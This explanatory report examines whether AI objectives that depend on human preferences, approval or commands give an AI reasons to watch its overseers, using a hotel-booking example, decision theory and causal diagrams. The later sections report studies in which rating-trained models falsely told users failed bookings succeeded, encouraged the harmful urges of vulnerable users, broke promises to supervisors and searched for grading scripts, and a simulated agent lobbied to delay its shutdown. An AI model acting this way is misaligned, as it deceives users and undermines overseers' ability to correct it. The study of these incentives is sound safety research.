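# Surveillance of overseers as an incentive created by preference-sensitive objectives

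## What does it mean for an AI's goal to depend on human attitudes?

An AI system that acts on its own needs an objective, which is a standard for telling good actions from bad ones. A chess program's objective is to win, and whether it has won doesn't depend on how its owner feels. A personal assistant is meant to help a particular person, so its objective is *preference-sensitive*, which means that how far the AI fulfils it depends on human attitudes such as preferences, approval or commands.

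If an AI's success depends on what a person wants, then facts about that person are useful, and an AI that is good at pursuing its objective has a reason to collect them. That person is usually also the AI's overseer. The AI could ask her what she wants, but it could also read her messages, build a profile of her habits, or try things out to see how she reacts.

Most of what follows can be explained with a small example. Rob, a software assistant, has to decide whether to book Alice a hotel for her work trip next week.

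### A fixed goal, and three that depend on Alice

The standard example of a fixed goal is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment made famous by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk. In the version retold in *Book Review*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, someone orders an AI to make paperclips. Once the AI is powerful enough, it bulldozes forests to open new mines, makes the paperclips uselessly tiny to make more of them, and attacks anyone who tries to switch it off, because being switched off would stop it from making paperclips.

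An AI with a fixed goal may still need to learn about people. A paperclip-making AI, for example, has every reason to find out who can switch it off. But its owner's preferences are useful to it only for getting around the owner. If Rob's goal were to book as many hotel rooms as possible, Alice's taste in hotels would matter only if it interfered with the bookings.

Rob's goal could instead be to satisfy Alice's *latent preferences* (written θ in formulas), meaning what she wants, whether or not she has said or shown it. Suppose she sleeps badly and needs a quiet room but has never mentioned it. Rob then does well only if the room is quiet. Anthropic asks for something close to this from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith's document on how the company wants those models to behave, tells the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them,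 and "background desiderata", which are standards the user might not mention even when asked to explain those goals. Its example is a programmer who would prefer the code to stay in the same language. It also tells the model not to assume too much about what people "really" want, and to ask when a request is ambiguous.

Rob could instead aim for Alice's *approval*, such as a five-star rating after the trip, which is much easier to measure than θ. But a rating is an event that Rob can bring about in more than one way. *Book Review* describes a hypothetical robot whose reward is hearing its owner say thank you. A weak robot has to take out the rubbish to be thanked, while a strong one can hold the owner at gunpoint until they have said it a million times. Rob might do something milder, such as picking a hotel with an impressive lobby and not telling Alice the price.

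The last possibility is that the goal depends on *commands*. Alice says "book me somewhere near the station", and Rob succeeds by doing so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's models roughly this way. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, it says, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should instead follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority.

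Command-following is probably the least intrusive of the three, but carrying out an order still takes some knowledge of the person who gave it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that to understand the intention behind an instruction, an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction, as well as a firm grasp of the speaker's preferences and values. A command-following Rob that tries to carry out orders as intended has reason to seek much of the same information about people as a preference-satisfying Rob.

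The three goals can still favor different hotels for the same booking. Alice asks for somewhere near the station, would give top marks to the place with the pool, and would sleep well only in the dull hotel up the hill. Beyond latent preferences, Gabriel also considers what a person would want if rational and informed, and what is objectively good for them. Those targets are harder for Rob to meet because Alice cannot report them. For example, she has no view about the roadworks outside her window if she does not know they are there.

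### Why build an AI this way

The main reason to make an AI's goal depend on human attitudes is that objectives people write by hand tend to go wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. Gabriel cites a real case in which an AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points scored highly by going in circles and never finished the race.

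Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks these cases show a fault in how the field sets up its problems. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" of AI in which people supply the objective and the machine does the rest. This works for chess, but outside the laboratory people have very little chance of specifying what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will defend it against interference. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

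The third principle matters most for surveillance. Russell points out that if a machine is unsure of its objective but can never learn more about it, the uncertainty makes no difference, because the machine can average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed objective, as though it were certain. The uncertainty changes its behaviour only when more evidence might arrive. The new model is therefore distinctive because information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running.

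People's preferences are hard to infer from their behaviour, though. Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences fit any given behaviour, so choosing among them requires controversial assumptions about how rational people are. If Alice always books the cheapest room, she may like cheap rooms, or her employer may audit her expenses. People also choose things that harm them.

### The assistance game

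Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already given these ideas a mathematical form, now known as an *assistance game*. A human and a robot see each other's actions and receive the same payoff, and θ determines how much any outcome is worth. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only probabilities over what it might be.

The robot always aims at reward for the human, and only its estimate of what that reward consists of changes. It does not copy the human's goals. People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, but, in the paper's words, "we don't want the robot to want coffee".

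An example from the paper shows how behaviour comes to carry information. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. Then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The human's preference lies between 0 (only staples matter) and 1 (only paperclips matter). Suppose it is 0.52, so that a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If only her own items counted, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot with no other clue would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does best by giving up 0.04 at first to show the robot her preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach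 and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody wrote teaching or learning into the objective of either.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this set-up in which the game runs for many rounds. The human's preference can differ from one round to the next, so last month's evidence about Alice may be out of date. The assistant sees her action and the payoff that follows, but never the preference itself.

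In both models, the robot sees the human's moves by assumption and does not choose how closely to observe her. A real assistant has permissions, logs and possibly a microphone, so it can often choose to observe its user more closely.

### Ratings in practice

Approval is the most widely used version, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a central framework for aligning language models, and Lambert (2025), in a textbook with the same title, calls it the tool most associated with rapid progress in the later stages of their training. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers that people have written. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing a perfect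 one. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores every answer. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Newer variants replace the human judges with another AI, or with automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

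The fit with Rob and Alice is loose. The model learns what the annotators who compare answers tend to like, and Alice may not be much like them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that annotators usually have to pick a winner even when they find two answers impossible to compare, which makes them look less rational than they are. Ratings also shaped the finished model, but that does not prove the model is trying to get good ratings, so any argument that treats a present-day chatbot as an approval-seeker needs some other reason to think it is one.

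### Overseers and surveillance

An *overseer* is a person whose wishes, ratings or commands an AI should follow, and who can correct it or switch it off. A personal assistant's overseer is usually its user, but there can be others. Alice can cancel the booking or delete Rob, and the company that makes Rob can retrain it.

*Surveillance* here means monitoring, modelling or predicting a person beyond what they chose to tell the AI. Surveillance in this sense can be open and well-meaning, despite the word's sinister connotations, and much of it is what people buy assistants to do.

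Monitoring is observing what a person does as they do it. For example, Rob monitors Alice if it follows her inbox and notices a friend's message offering a spare room. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal AI agents, notes that these agents draw on sources containing far more information than a user would need to share for any single request.

Modelling means building a lasting picture of someone from such scraps, as an assistant does when it saves notes about its users. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) finds that a remark like "keep it brief", once stored in such notes, goes on to shape answers to questions the user did not have in mind when making it, and can silently remove information they needed. When Alice chose to say "keep it brief", she did not mean to tell Rob that she would rather not hear about the cancellation fee.

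Predicting means working out what a person will do or say before they do. If Rob concludes that Alice would say yes to the hotel by the station and books it without asking, it is acting on a prediction. The prediction may well be right, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) cautions that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information.

The boundary is not always sharp. Alice might let Rob see her calendar so that it can arrange meetings, and Rob might infer from a standing Tuesday appointment that she has a bad back and needs a firm mattress. Under the definition, this counts as surveillance even if she is delighted with the mattress, because she shared her calendar but not what Rob inferred from it.

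### The source of the goal and the check on it

Rob might study many people. For example, it could learn that a certain receptionist gives discounts late in the evening, and use that. But the receptionist's wishes are just facts about the world, like a train timetable, and have no bearing on whether Rob has done its job.

Alice is different because her attitudes determine what counts as success and her decisions can also stop Rob. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents that act without waiting for orders, gives both roles to one person. It says the agent should remain uncertain about its principal's preferences and preserve the channels through which the principal can correct, redirect or stop it. But the same facts about Alice can help Rob both serve her and avoid her oversight. If Rob knows that she never reads a receipt for less than £200, it can spare her pointless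 queries, but it also knows exactly how much it can spend without her noticing.

How worrying this is depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with the relation between employer and employee, where misalignment arises because employees have desires of their own. An AI, they say, has none, so its misalignment comes entirely from not knowing what the human knows. On that view, whatever Rob learns about Alice reduces the problem. But Rob's objective may be slightly wrong, as hand-written objectives tend to be. Alice's ability to catch the mistake then matters a great deal, and a Rob that knows her very well is harder to catch. Even a well-meaning Rob may see less reason to wait for Alice's decision once it can predict what she will decide, a problem that researchers study with a model called the off-switch game.

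The question is whether an AI that serves people's wishes thereby gains a reason to watch them more closely than they would like, and whether some design could keep the service without the watching. No single body of work answers it. Decision theory covers how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a choice, research on assistance games and preference learning covers how a machine gets that information, privacy research covers what the person loses, and writing on AI alignment covers the effect on human control. The connections between these fields are often inferences. For example, it is a published result that a robot in an assistance game has a reason to learn about its human, but it takes a further step to conclude that Rob has a reason to read Alice's email. That step holds only if Rob would learn something from the email that could change the booking, and if reading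 it is better than asking her, after accounting for how Alice feels about having her email read.

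## Why is knowledge of the overseer worth something to such an AI?

In decision theory, the *value of information* (VoI) is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it decides. This differs from the amount of information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which depends only on probabilities. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, illustrated the difference with an example. If losing all one's money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally unlikely, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, but someone with a decision to make would much rather have advance warning of the loss.

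### The hotel in numbers

The hotel example comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Neth (2025) does the calculation in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know what it would be worth to her. Its value could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, where zero means she is as well off as if Rob booked nothing. The average is 10, so if Rob has to decide immediately, it should book.

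Now suppose Rob can first find out what the hotel is worth to Alice. There is a 60% chance that its value to her is above zero, in which case it averages 30 and Rob books. Otherwise Rob doesn't book and gets zero. Before finding out, Rob can therefore expect 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than from booking blind. The extra 8 comes entirely from avoiding bad bookings, since there was a 40% chance that the hotel would leave Alice worse off, by 20 on average.

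Neth gets to 18 by having Rob propose the hotel and then do whatever Alice decides. But nothing in the sum depends on there being a proposal. It needs only the chance that she wants the hotel, how much she would gain from it, and a Rob that acts on the answer. Rob would expect the same 18 if it learned her view from an email to a friend, or from a model of her good enough to predict her answer every time. This is an inference from Neth's example, but it fits the standard definition. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define value of information by taking a diagram of the decision, adding a link that lets the agent observe the fact, and checking whether the best achievable score goes up. How the agent comes to observe the fact plays no part in the definition. (They also prove that a test on the diagram alone can pick out which facts might have value.)

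Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the fact for a fee. The most anyone should pay is an upper limit on the value of any real method of finding out. For this one booking, the limit is 8, whether Rob asks Alice, searches her inbox or tracks her for a month. These methods differ in accuracy and in the resources they use, and even asking takes up Alice's time.

Rob can get the full 8 by learning only whether the hotel's value to Alice is above or below zero. Knowing the exact figure would add nothing. A rougher clue can be worth nearly as much. Suppose Rob can tell from an old message only whether the value is above or below 10. If it is above, the average is 35 and Rob books. If it is below, the average is −15 and Rob doesn't. Each happens half the time, so Rob can expect 17.5, and the clue is worth 7.5.

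### Good's theorem

The hotel sum is one case of a general result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or first learn which of several possible findings is true. Write p(E) for the probability of finding E, EU(f) for the expected utility of action f on the agent's present beliefs, and EU(f | E) for its expected utility once the agent has learned E. Good proved that

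Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, which is the expected utility of the action that currently looks best. The left-hand side is the value of choosing after learning, which is the expected utility of the action that looks best given each finding, averaged over the findings according to how likely they are.

To prove this, let f\* be the action that looks best now. It will still be available whatever the agent learns, so the best action after learning E is at least as good as f\* given E. That holds for every finding, so it also holds on average. The average of EU(f\* | E) over all the findings is EU(f\*), the right-hand side.

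Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax system to maximise total after-tax income. It can impose one system on the whole United States, or give each state whichever system works best there. The second approach can't do worse, because at worst every state ends up with the same system.

The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the agent learns. Otherwise, looking is strictly better in expectation. Looking can still turn out badly, since true evidence can mislead, but an agent can't expect beforehand to do worse by looking.

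The theorem holds only if learning is free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that it requires no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. Learning must also leave the agent's options and the value of their outcomes unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Rob could make a similar mistake. If Alice discovers that Rob went through her email to choose a hotel, she may no longer want the hotel, or may not want to keep using Rob. The 8 would then overstate what Rob gains from the search.

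The other conditions concern the agent itself, which must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by *conditionalization*. This means that after learning E, its new probability for any claim equals its old probability for that claim given E. Skyrms stresses that the agent must not only update this way but also be sure beforehand that it will.

Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn more before they choose. Alice faces that kind of decision when she considers whether to let Rob into her inbox. Suppose she would love the hotel Rob is about to book, but her inbox contains an old complaint about the chain's breakfasts. Rob has good reason to look because it doesn't know what is there, while Alice, who does know, has good reason to keep it out because the complaint could put it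 off the hotel. So Good's argument can give Rob a reason to want access without giving Alice a reason to grant it, even if they want exactly the same thing.

### What raises the value and what removes it

How much the knowledge is worth depends on Rob's beliefs about Alice. The second and third rows below are Neth's cases, and the others use the same arithmetic.

| What Rob thinks the hotel is worth to Alice | Expected result without knowing | Expected result with knowing | Value of knowing |
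|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| −90 to 110 | 10 | 30.25 | 20.25 |

The range is 100 points wide in each of the first four rows, and only its midpoint changes. Knowing is worth most in the first row, where Rob is indifferent between the options. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, published in *Decision Analysis*, shows more generally that, under quite broad conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between their options, and less as they come to favour one of them.

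The last row has the same average as the second but twice the range, and knowledge of the overseer is worth about two and a half times as much. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) find both patterns in a model where the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to let the human decide grows as the curve widens and shrinks as the action's expected value moves away from zero. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about the value of information.

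Higher stakes also make knowledge of the overseer worth more. If Rob were choosing a flat for Alice, and every number in the base example were ten times as large, knowing her preferences would be worth 80.

Uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. In the fourth row, Rob is very unsure how much Alice would like the hotel but sure she would like it at least a little, so it will book the hotel no matter what it learns. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, concludes that features of the decision and of the person making it have no consistent effect on what information is worth. Risk aversion is one of these features, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts, so a more cautious Rob might be either more or less keen to look.

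Information is worth nothing when no possible finding would change the decision. This can happen even when the information is about Alice's wishes and Rob is unsure whether to book. In the base example, suppose Rob can learn only whether the hotel is worth more than 50 to her. If it is, Rob books. If it isn't, the remaining values average 5, so Rob still books. The expected value is therefore 10 with or without the information.

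So Rob has an incentive to learn only those facts about Alice that could change what it does. It has no use for her medical records unless something in them could change which room it books, though many more of those records become relevant if it also plans her meals. Some facts are useful repeatedly. If Alice sleeps badly, that matters for every hotel Rob will ever book for her, so finding it out may be worthwhile even if it adds little to any single trip. Neth's example covers only one booking, but the same calculation applies to each later one.

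Howard's example shows why facts about other people's decisions can be valuable. A company is bidding for a contract, and it is unsure of both its own costs and the lowest rival bid. Without more information, its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit. Howard joked that this demonstrated the payoff from industrial espionage. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, so uncertainty alone can't explain the gap. Knowing the rival bid is worth more because it lets the company control whether it wins.

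Alice's wishes matter to Rob in roughly the way the rival bid matters to the company, because they determine whether a booking succeeds at all. Howard also found that learning both facts together would add 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total from learning each alone. The difference is small here, but it shows that summing the separate values of facts about Alice can understate what a profile of her is worth to Rob.

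### When an agent would refuse free information

Good's conditions can fail, and Neth gives three reasons why a capable AI might turn down free information about what people want.

An AI might not maximise expected utility. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Evidence is sometimes misleading, so an agent that especially fears being led into disaster may prefer not to see it. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable. Neth thinks it is reasonable to consider building AI like this, since many people are this cautious and may want their assistants to be too.

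An AI might also have *imprecise credences*, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Rob might put the chance that Alice wants the hotel between 40% and 70%. Learning something can widen this range, and the AI may then make a choice that is worse by its own earlier standards. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) discusses this problem. Developers may again have reason to build AI this way, so that it doesn't invent precise probabilities where the evidence doesn't support them.

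Neth's third reason, that an AI may doubt it will update correctly, applies even to an AI that maximises expected utility with precise probabilities. Conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction. A sufficiently advanced AI would presumably know this about itself.

*Rational Aversion to Information* uses a betting example to show how such doubt can make it better not to know. Someone will flip a coin of unknown bias twice, and Ann can bet on the second flip. A modest bet wins or loses $1, and a reckless one wins $2 or loses $10. If she bets without seeing the first flip, her expected gain is at most zero. If she sees it, she should give the second flip a two-thirds chance of matching and take the modest bet, for an expected gain of about 33 cents. But she suspects that she may become far too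 confident and take the reckless bet, which loses $2 on average at the true odds. If she puts the chance of this above one in seven, she should avoid seeing the first flip, even if she would have reasoned perfectly.

Neth then proves a general version. If an agent has any doubt about its own updating, free information has negative value for some set of choices. The proof relies on some assumptions, chiefly that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which action is really best. Under that same assumption, doubt can never make information more valuable.

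Rob would prefer not to learn what Alice wants if it expected to draw exactly the wrong conclusion often enough, booking when it shouldn't and holding back when it should. In the base example, it would have to expect this about 31% of the time. If it were already 90% sure that she wanted the hotel, as in the third row of the table, a little over 1% would be enough. So doubt about updating removes the incentive most easily where the incentive was already weak.

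Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59, and you can tell where it points only to within one place. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, or for a similar bet on odd. If the hand is at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you should decide without looking. Rob's information about Alice will also be imprecise, but glancing at the clock misleads you because the right bet changes with every step of the hand. The right decision about booking the hotel changes only once, at zero, where a mistake does Alice very little harm.

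Skyrms describes a failure in *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent rates an action partly by what the action is a sign of. Such an agent may refuse a free look into a box because it expects that, after looking, it will act in a way that suggests the box is empty. Ordinary facts about where Alice likes to sleep don't seem to create such puzzles.

These arguments weaken the case for safe AI more than the case for worrying about surveillance. Neth argues against the hope of proving that an AI uncertain about human preferences will always defer to people, and a single exception would defeat such a proof. Surveillance is a concern even if the AI has an incentive to learn about Alice only in a good share of everyday decisions. Neth summarizes the value of information as "sometimes negative, but not always". Neth also argues that misleading answers from Alice could make Rob stop deferring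 to her, but Rob would still have a reason to hear them.

These reasons don't necessarily make an AI more respectful either. An AI that refuses free information may refuse to read Alice's mail, but it may also refuse to ask her what she wants. An AI that doubts it will update correctly might prefer to ask, because a plain "no" is easier to interpret than ten years of email, but that depends on where it thinks it is likely to make mistakes.

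### From incentive to behaviour

An incentive in this sense means only that certain actions would score well, and existing AIs may not respond to it. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximising expected utility, but grants that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A language model has no component dedicated to working out whether an email is worth reading.

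Training could still produce the behaviour without any such component. Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to predict what machine learning systems will do when trained to optimise an objective. If developers reward Rob for good bookings, and some versions of Rob happen to check the user's inbox first, those versions will tend to book better hotels and training will favour them. But this requires that Rob has access to an inbox during training, that the reward reflects what users want, and that training runs long enough to find the strategy. If any of these conditions is missing, the incentive may not visibly affect what Rob does.

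The company that builds Rob has the same incentive and can act on it directly. If access to Alice's calendar makes her bookings noticeably better, the company has a reason to give Rob that access, even if Rob would never have sought it on its own.

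## How does the objective change what the AI wants to know?

One objection is that any capable AI would watch the people who can stop it, whatever its goal. Even the version of Rob that only wants to book as many rooms as possible has a reason to watch Alice, because she can cancel its bookings. If this reason fully explains the surveillance, preference-sensitive objectives have little to do with it.

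Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that almost any agent with a *settled* goal that takes time to achieve would do better if its overseers were less likely to step in. A goal is settled if the agent sees nothing to gain from correction. If overseers step in with probability v, and the agent loses L on average when they do, its expected loss is vL. Clark exempts agents that are unsure of their objective or expect overseers to catch their mistakes, since those agents can gain from an intervention.

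Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent of this kind running a car factory for 25 time steps. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the people press the button at the end of step six, but in any step the agent can build nine cars instead of ten in order to lobby them. Whenever lobbying had any effect, the agent lobbied for a later press. When each act of lobbying could delay the press by a step and a half or more, the people never pressed the button within the 25 steps. Holtman then raised the reward for electric cars built after the press. At 2 points the agent stopped lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

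The objection is right that a fixed goal gives an AI some interest in its overseers. But the factory agent cares only about when they press the button. Their reasons for no longer wanting petrol cars would matter to it only if knowing them helped it predict or delay the press.

Clark's formula also limits this interest. If Alice cancels one booking in twenty, perfect warning of her cancellations is worth at most a twentieth of a booking to a Rob that counts rooms. If she never cancels, it is worth nothing. By contrast, knowing Alice's view of the expensive hotel was worth 8 to a Rob that serves her preferences, whether or not she could cancel.

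### Reading an incentive off a graph

A *causal influence diagram* makes this comparison more exact. It is a graph of an agent's decision, its utility and the variables that link them. An arrow means one thing affects another, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

The test by Everitt and colleagues covers any fact that the decision does not itself affect. Such a fact can have value of information only if it is still connected to the agent's utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In symbols, the fact X is worthless if

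X ⊥ U | D, O

where D is the decision, O is everything else the agent observes, and U is the part of its utility that the decision can affect. The symbol ⊥ stands for *d-separation*, which means that every path between X and U is closed. They also prove the converse: if a path is open, there is some way of filling in the numbers that makes X worth knowing.

Whether a path is open depends on what the agent already knows. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of an app that recommends how many calories to eat. Physical activity affects the user's step count, and the app estimates walking distance from the step count alone. Once the app has the step count, the distance estimate adds nothing, because knowing the middle variable in a chain closes the path. Physical activity would still be worth knowing, but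 the app cannot measure it.

Knowing a common cause also blocks the path between its effects. If Alice's bad back explains both her Tuesday appointment and her taste for firm mattresses, the appointment is a clue to her taste in mattresses only until Rob knows about her back.

Observing a common effect, by contrast, opens a path between its causes that was closed. For example, a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake normally doesn't change how likely it is that there is a burglar, but if the alarm is known to be ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

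### One booking, three goals

The graphs below were drawn for this report's example of Rob and Alice and do not come from Everitt and colleagues. In each graph, θ is what Alice wants. It affects her *cancellation plan* (which bookings she would cancel) and her *rating rule* (how many stars she would give to any stay). Both are settled before Rob decides.

- **As many rooms as possible:** θ → cancellation plan → rooms booked ← Rob's choice
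- **Five stars:** θ → rating rule → stars ← Rob's choice
- **What Alice wants:** θ → how well the trip suits her ← Rob's choice, with a second route θ → cancellation plan → how well the trip suits her, and a side branch θ → rating rule

If Rob is counting rooms, θ affects its utility only through the cancellation plan. Until it knows the plan, Rob may still study θ for clues to it. That could take some effort, since Clark notes that people may step in out of caution, mercy, boredom or fear. Once Rob knows the plan, learning about θ has no further value to it.

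If Rob wants a five-star rating from Alice, it only needs to know how she rates hotels. If it knows that she gives five stars to any hotel with a good breakfast, it doesn't need to know whether she does so because she loves breakfast or out of sympathy for the kitchen staff.

When Rob's goal is what Alice wants, a direct arrow runs from θ to Rob's utility, and nothing else Rob observes can block it. So θ can be worth knowing even if Rob already knows the plan and the rating rule. The rule is now only a clue to θ, so Rob can ignore the rule once θ is known.

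Suppose again that the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice. Cancelling is a nuisance, so she cancels only if a hotel is worth less than −20 to her, and she politely gives five stars to anything she doesn't cancel. Once Rob learns that she won't cancel this one, the room-counter and the star-seeker need no further information. For a Rob that serves her preferences, the value is still somewhere between −20 and 60. Booking without knowing θ gives 20 on average. Knowing θ would raise the average to 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, because Rob could avoid the one in four chance that the hotel would leave her worse off. Learning θ is therefore worth 2.5 to this Rob and nothing to the other two.

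The interests also differ in whom they cover and when they run out.

| Rob's goal | Whose attitudes matter | What Rob needs to know | When θ stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many rooms as possible | Anyone who can stop it, including Alice's employer and Rob's maker | Whether and when they would step in | When Rob can predict that, or when nobody can stop it |
| Five stars | Whoever gives the rating | How they react to what they see | When Rob can predict the rating |
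| What Alice wants | Alice | What she wants, including things she has never said or acted on | When no further fact about her wants could change a booking |

A room-counting Rob may watch more people than a Rob that serves Alice, but it has less reason to watch any of them closely. A Rob that serves Alice has reason to learn more about her life, and to keep watching her because her tastes change.

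A Rob that serves Alice may want to know when she will intervene as well as what she wants, because the third graph still contains the cancellation plan. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare leaves an AI with a reason to manage its overseers, unless people's informed control over it counts as part of their welfare. On this view, a fixed goal would already give Rob an interest in Alice, and a preference-sensitive objective adds a deeper one.

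Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that it only works if the arrows in the diagram are correct. My tidy "cancellation plan" is an example of the second problem.

The real Alice probably has no plan until something annoys her, so a Rob that counts rooms would seldom reach the point where knowing θ has no value to it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) add in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a fact can have value of information even when the agent cannot observe it, as altitude does for a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken. The graphs therefore show what Rob would observe if it could, which may be more than it actually observes.

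### What training on ratings has taught models

Approval is the goal with the most experimental evidence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, which is close to Rob's job, the user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the model down if it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

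In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as to use drugs or steal. Williams and colleagues made most users respond well to sound advice and a minority respond well to having their urges encouraged. Background notes described this minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. The result held when the notes did not mention gullibility.

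The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the therapy chatbot's training data made little difference, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change in behavior.

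This is good evidence that training on ratings can make a model sensitive to facts about the rater. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, because the users were simulated and the researchers gave the model the clues, so it never had to look for them. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the individual paid annotator who will judge it. An assistant that is rated by its own user, and remembers that user, has much more information about its rater.

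The flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model is at least one likely case in a real product. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry forum post, attributes it to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and mentions that the company had to roll back an update. But flattering everybody takes far less knowledge of users than singling out the susceptible ones.

Later work has studied models rated by software. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences.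 Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. So the late version behaved much as the five-star graph predicts, following the rating rule even when the developer wanted the opposite.

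Some of these versions also looked for the rule, opening grading scripts or running searches aimed at them in up to a third of runs on some tests. This is closer to surveillance than anything in the 2024 experiments, but reading a grading script doesn't invade anyone's privacy. It is still unclear whether a model that does this would study a human rater in the same way.

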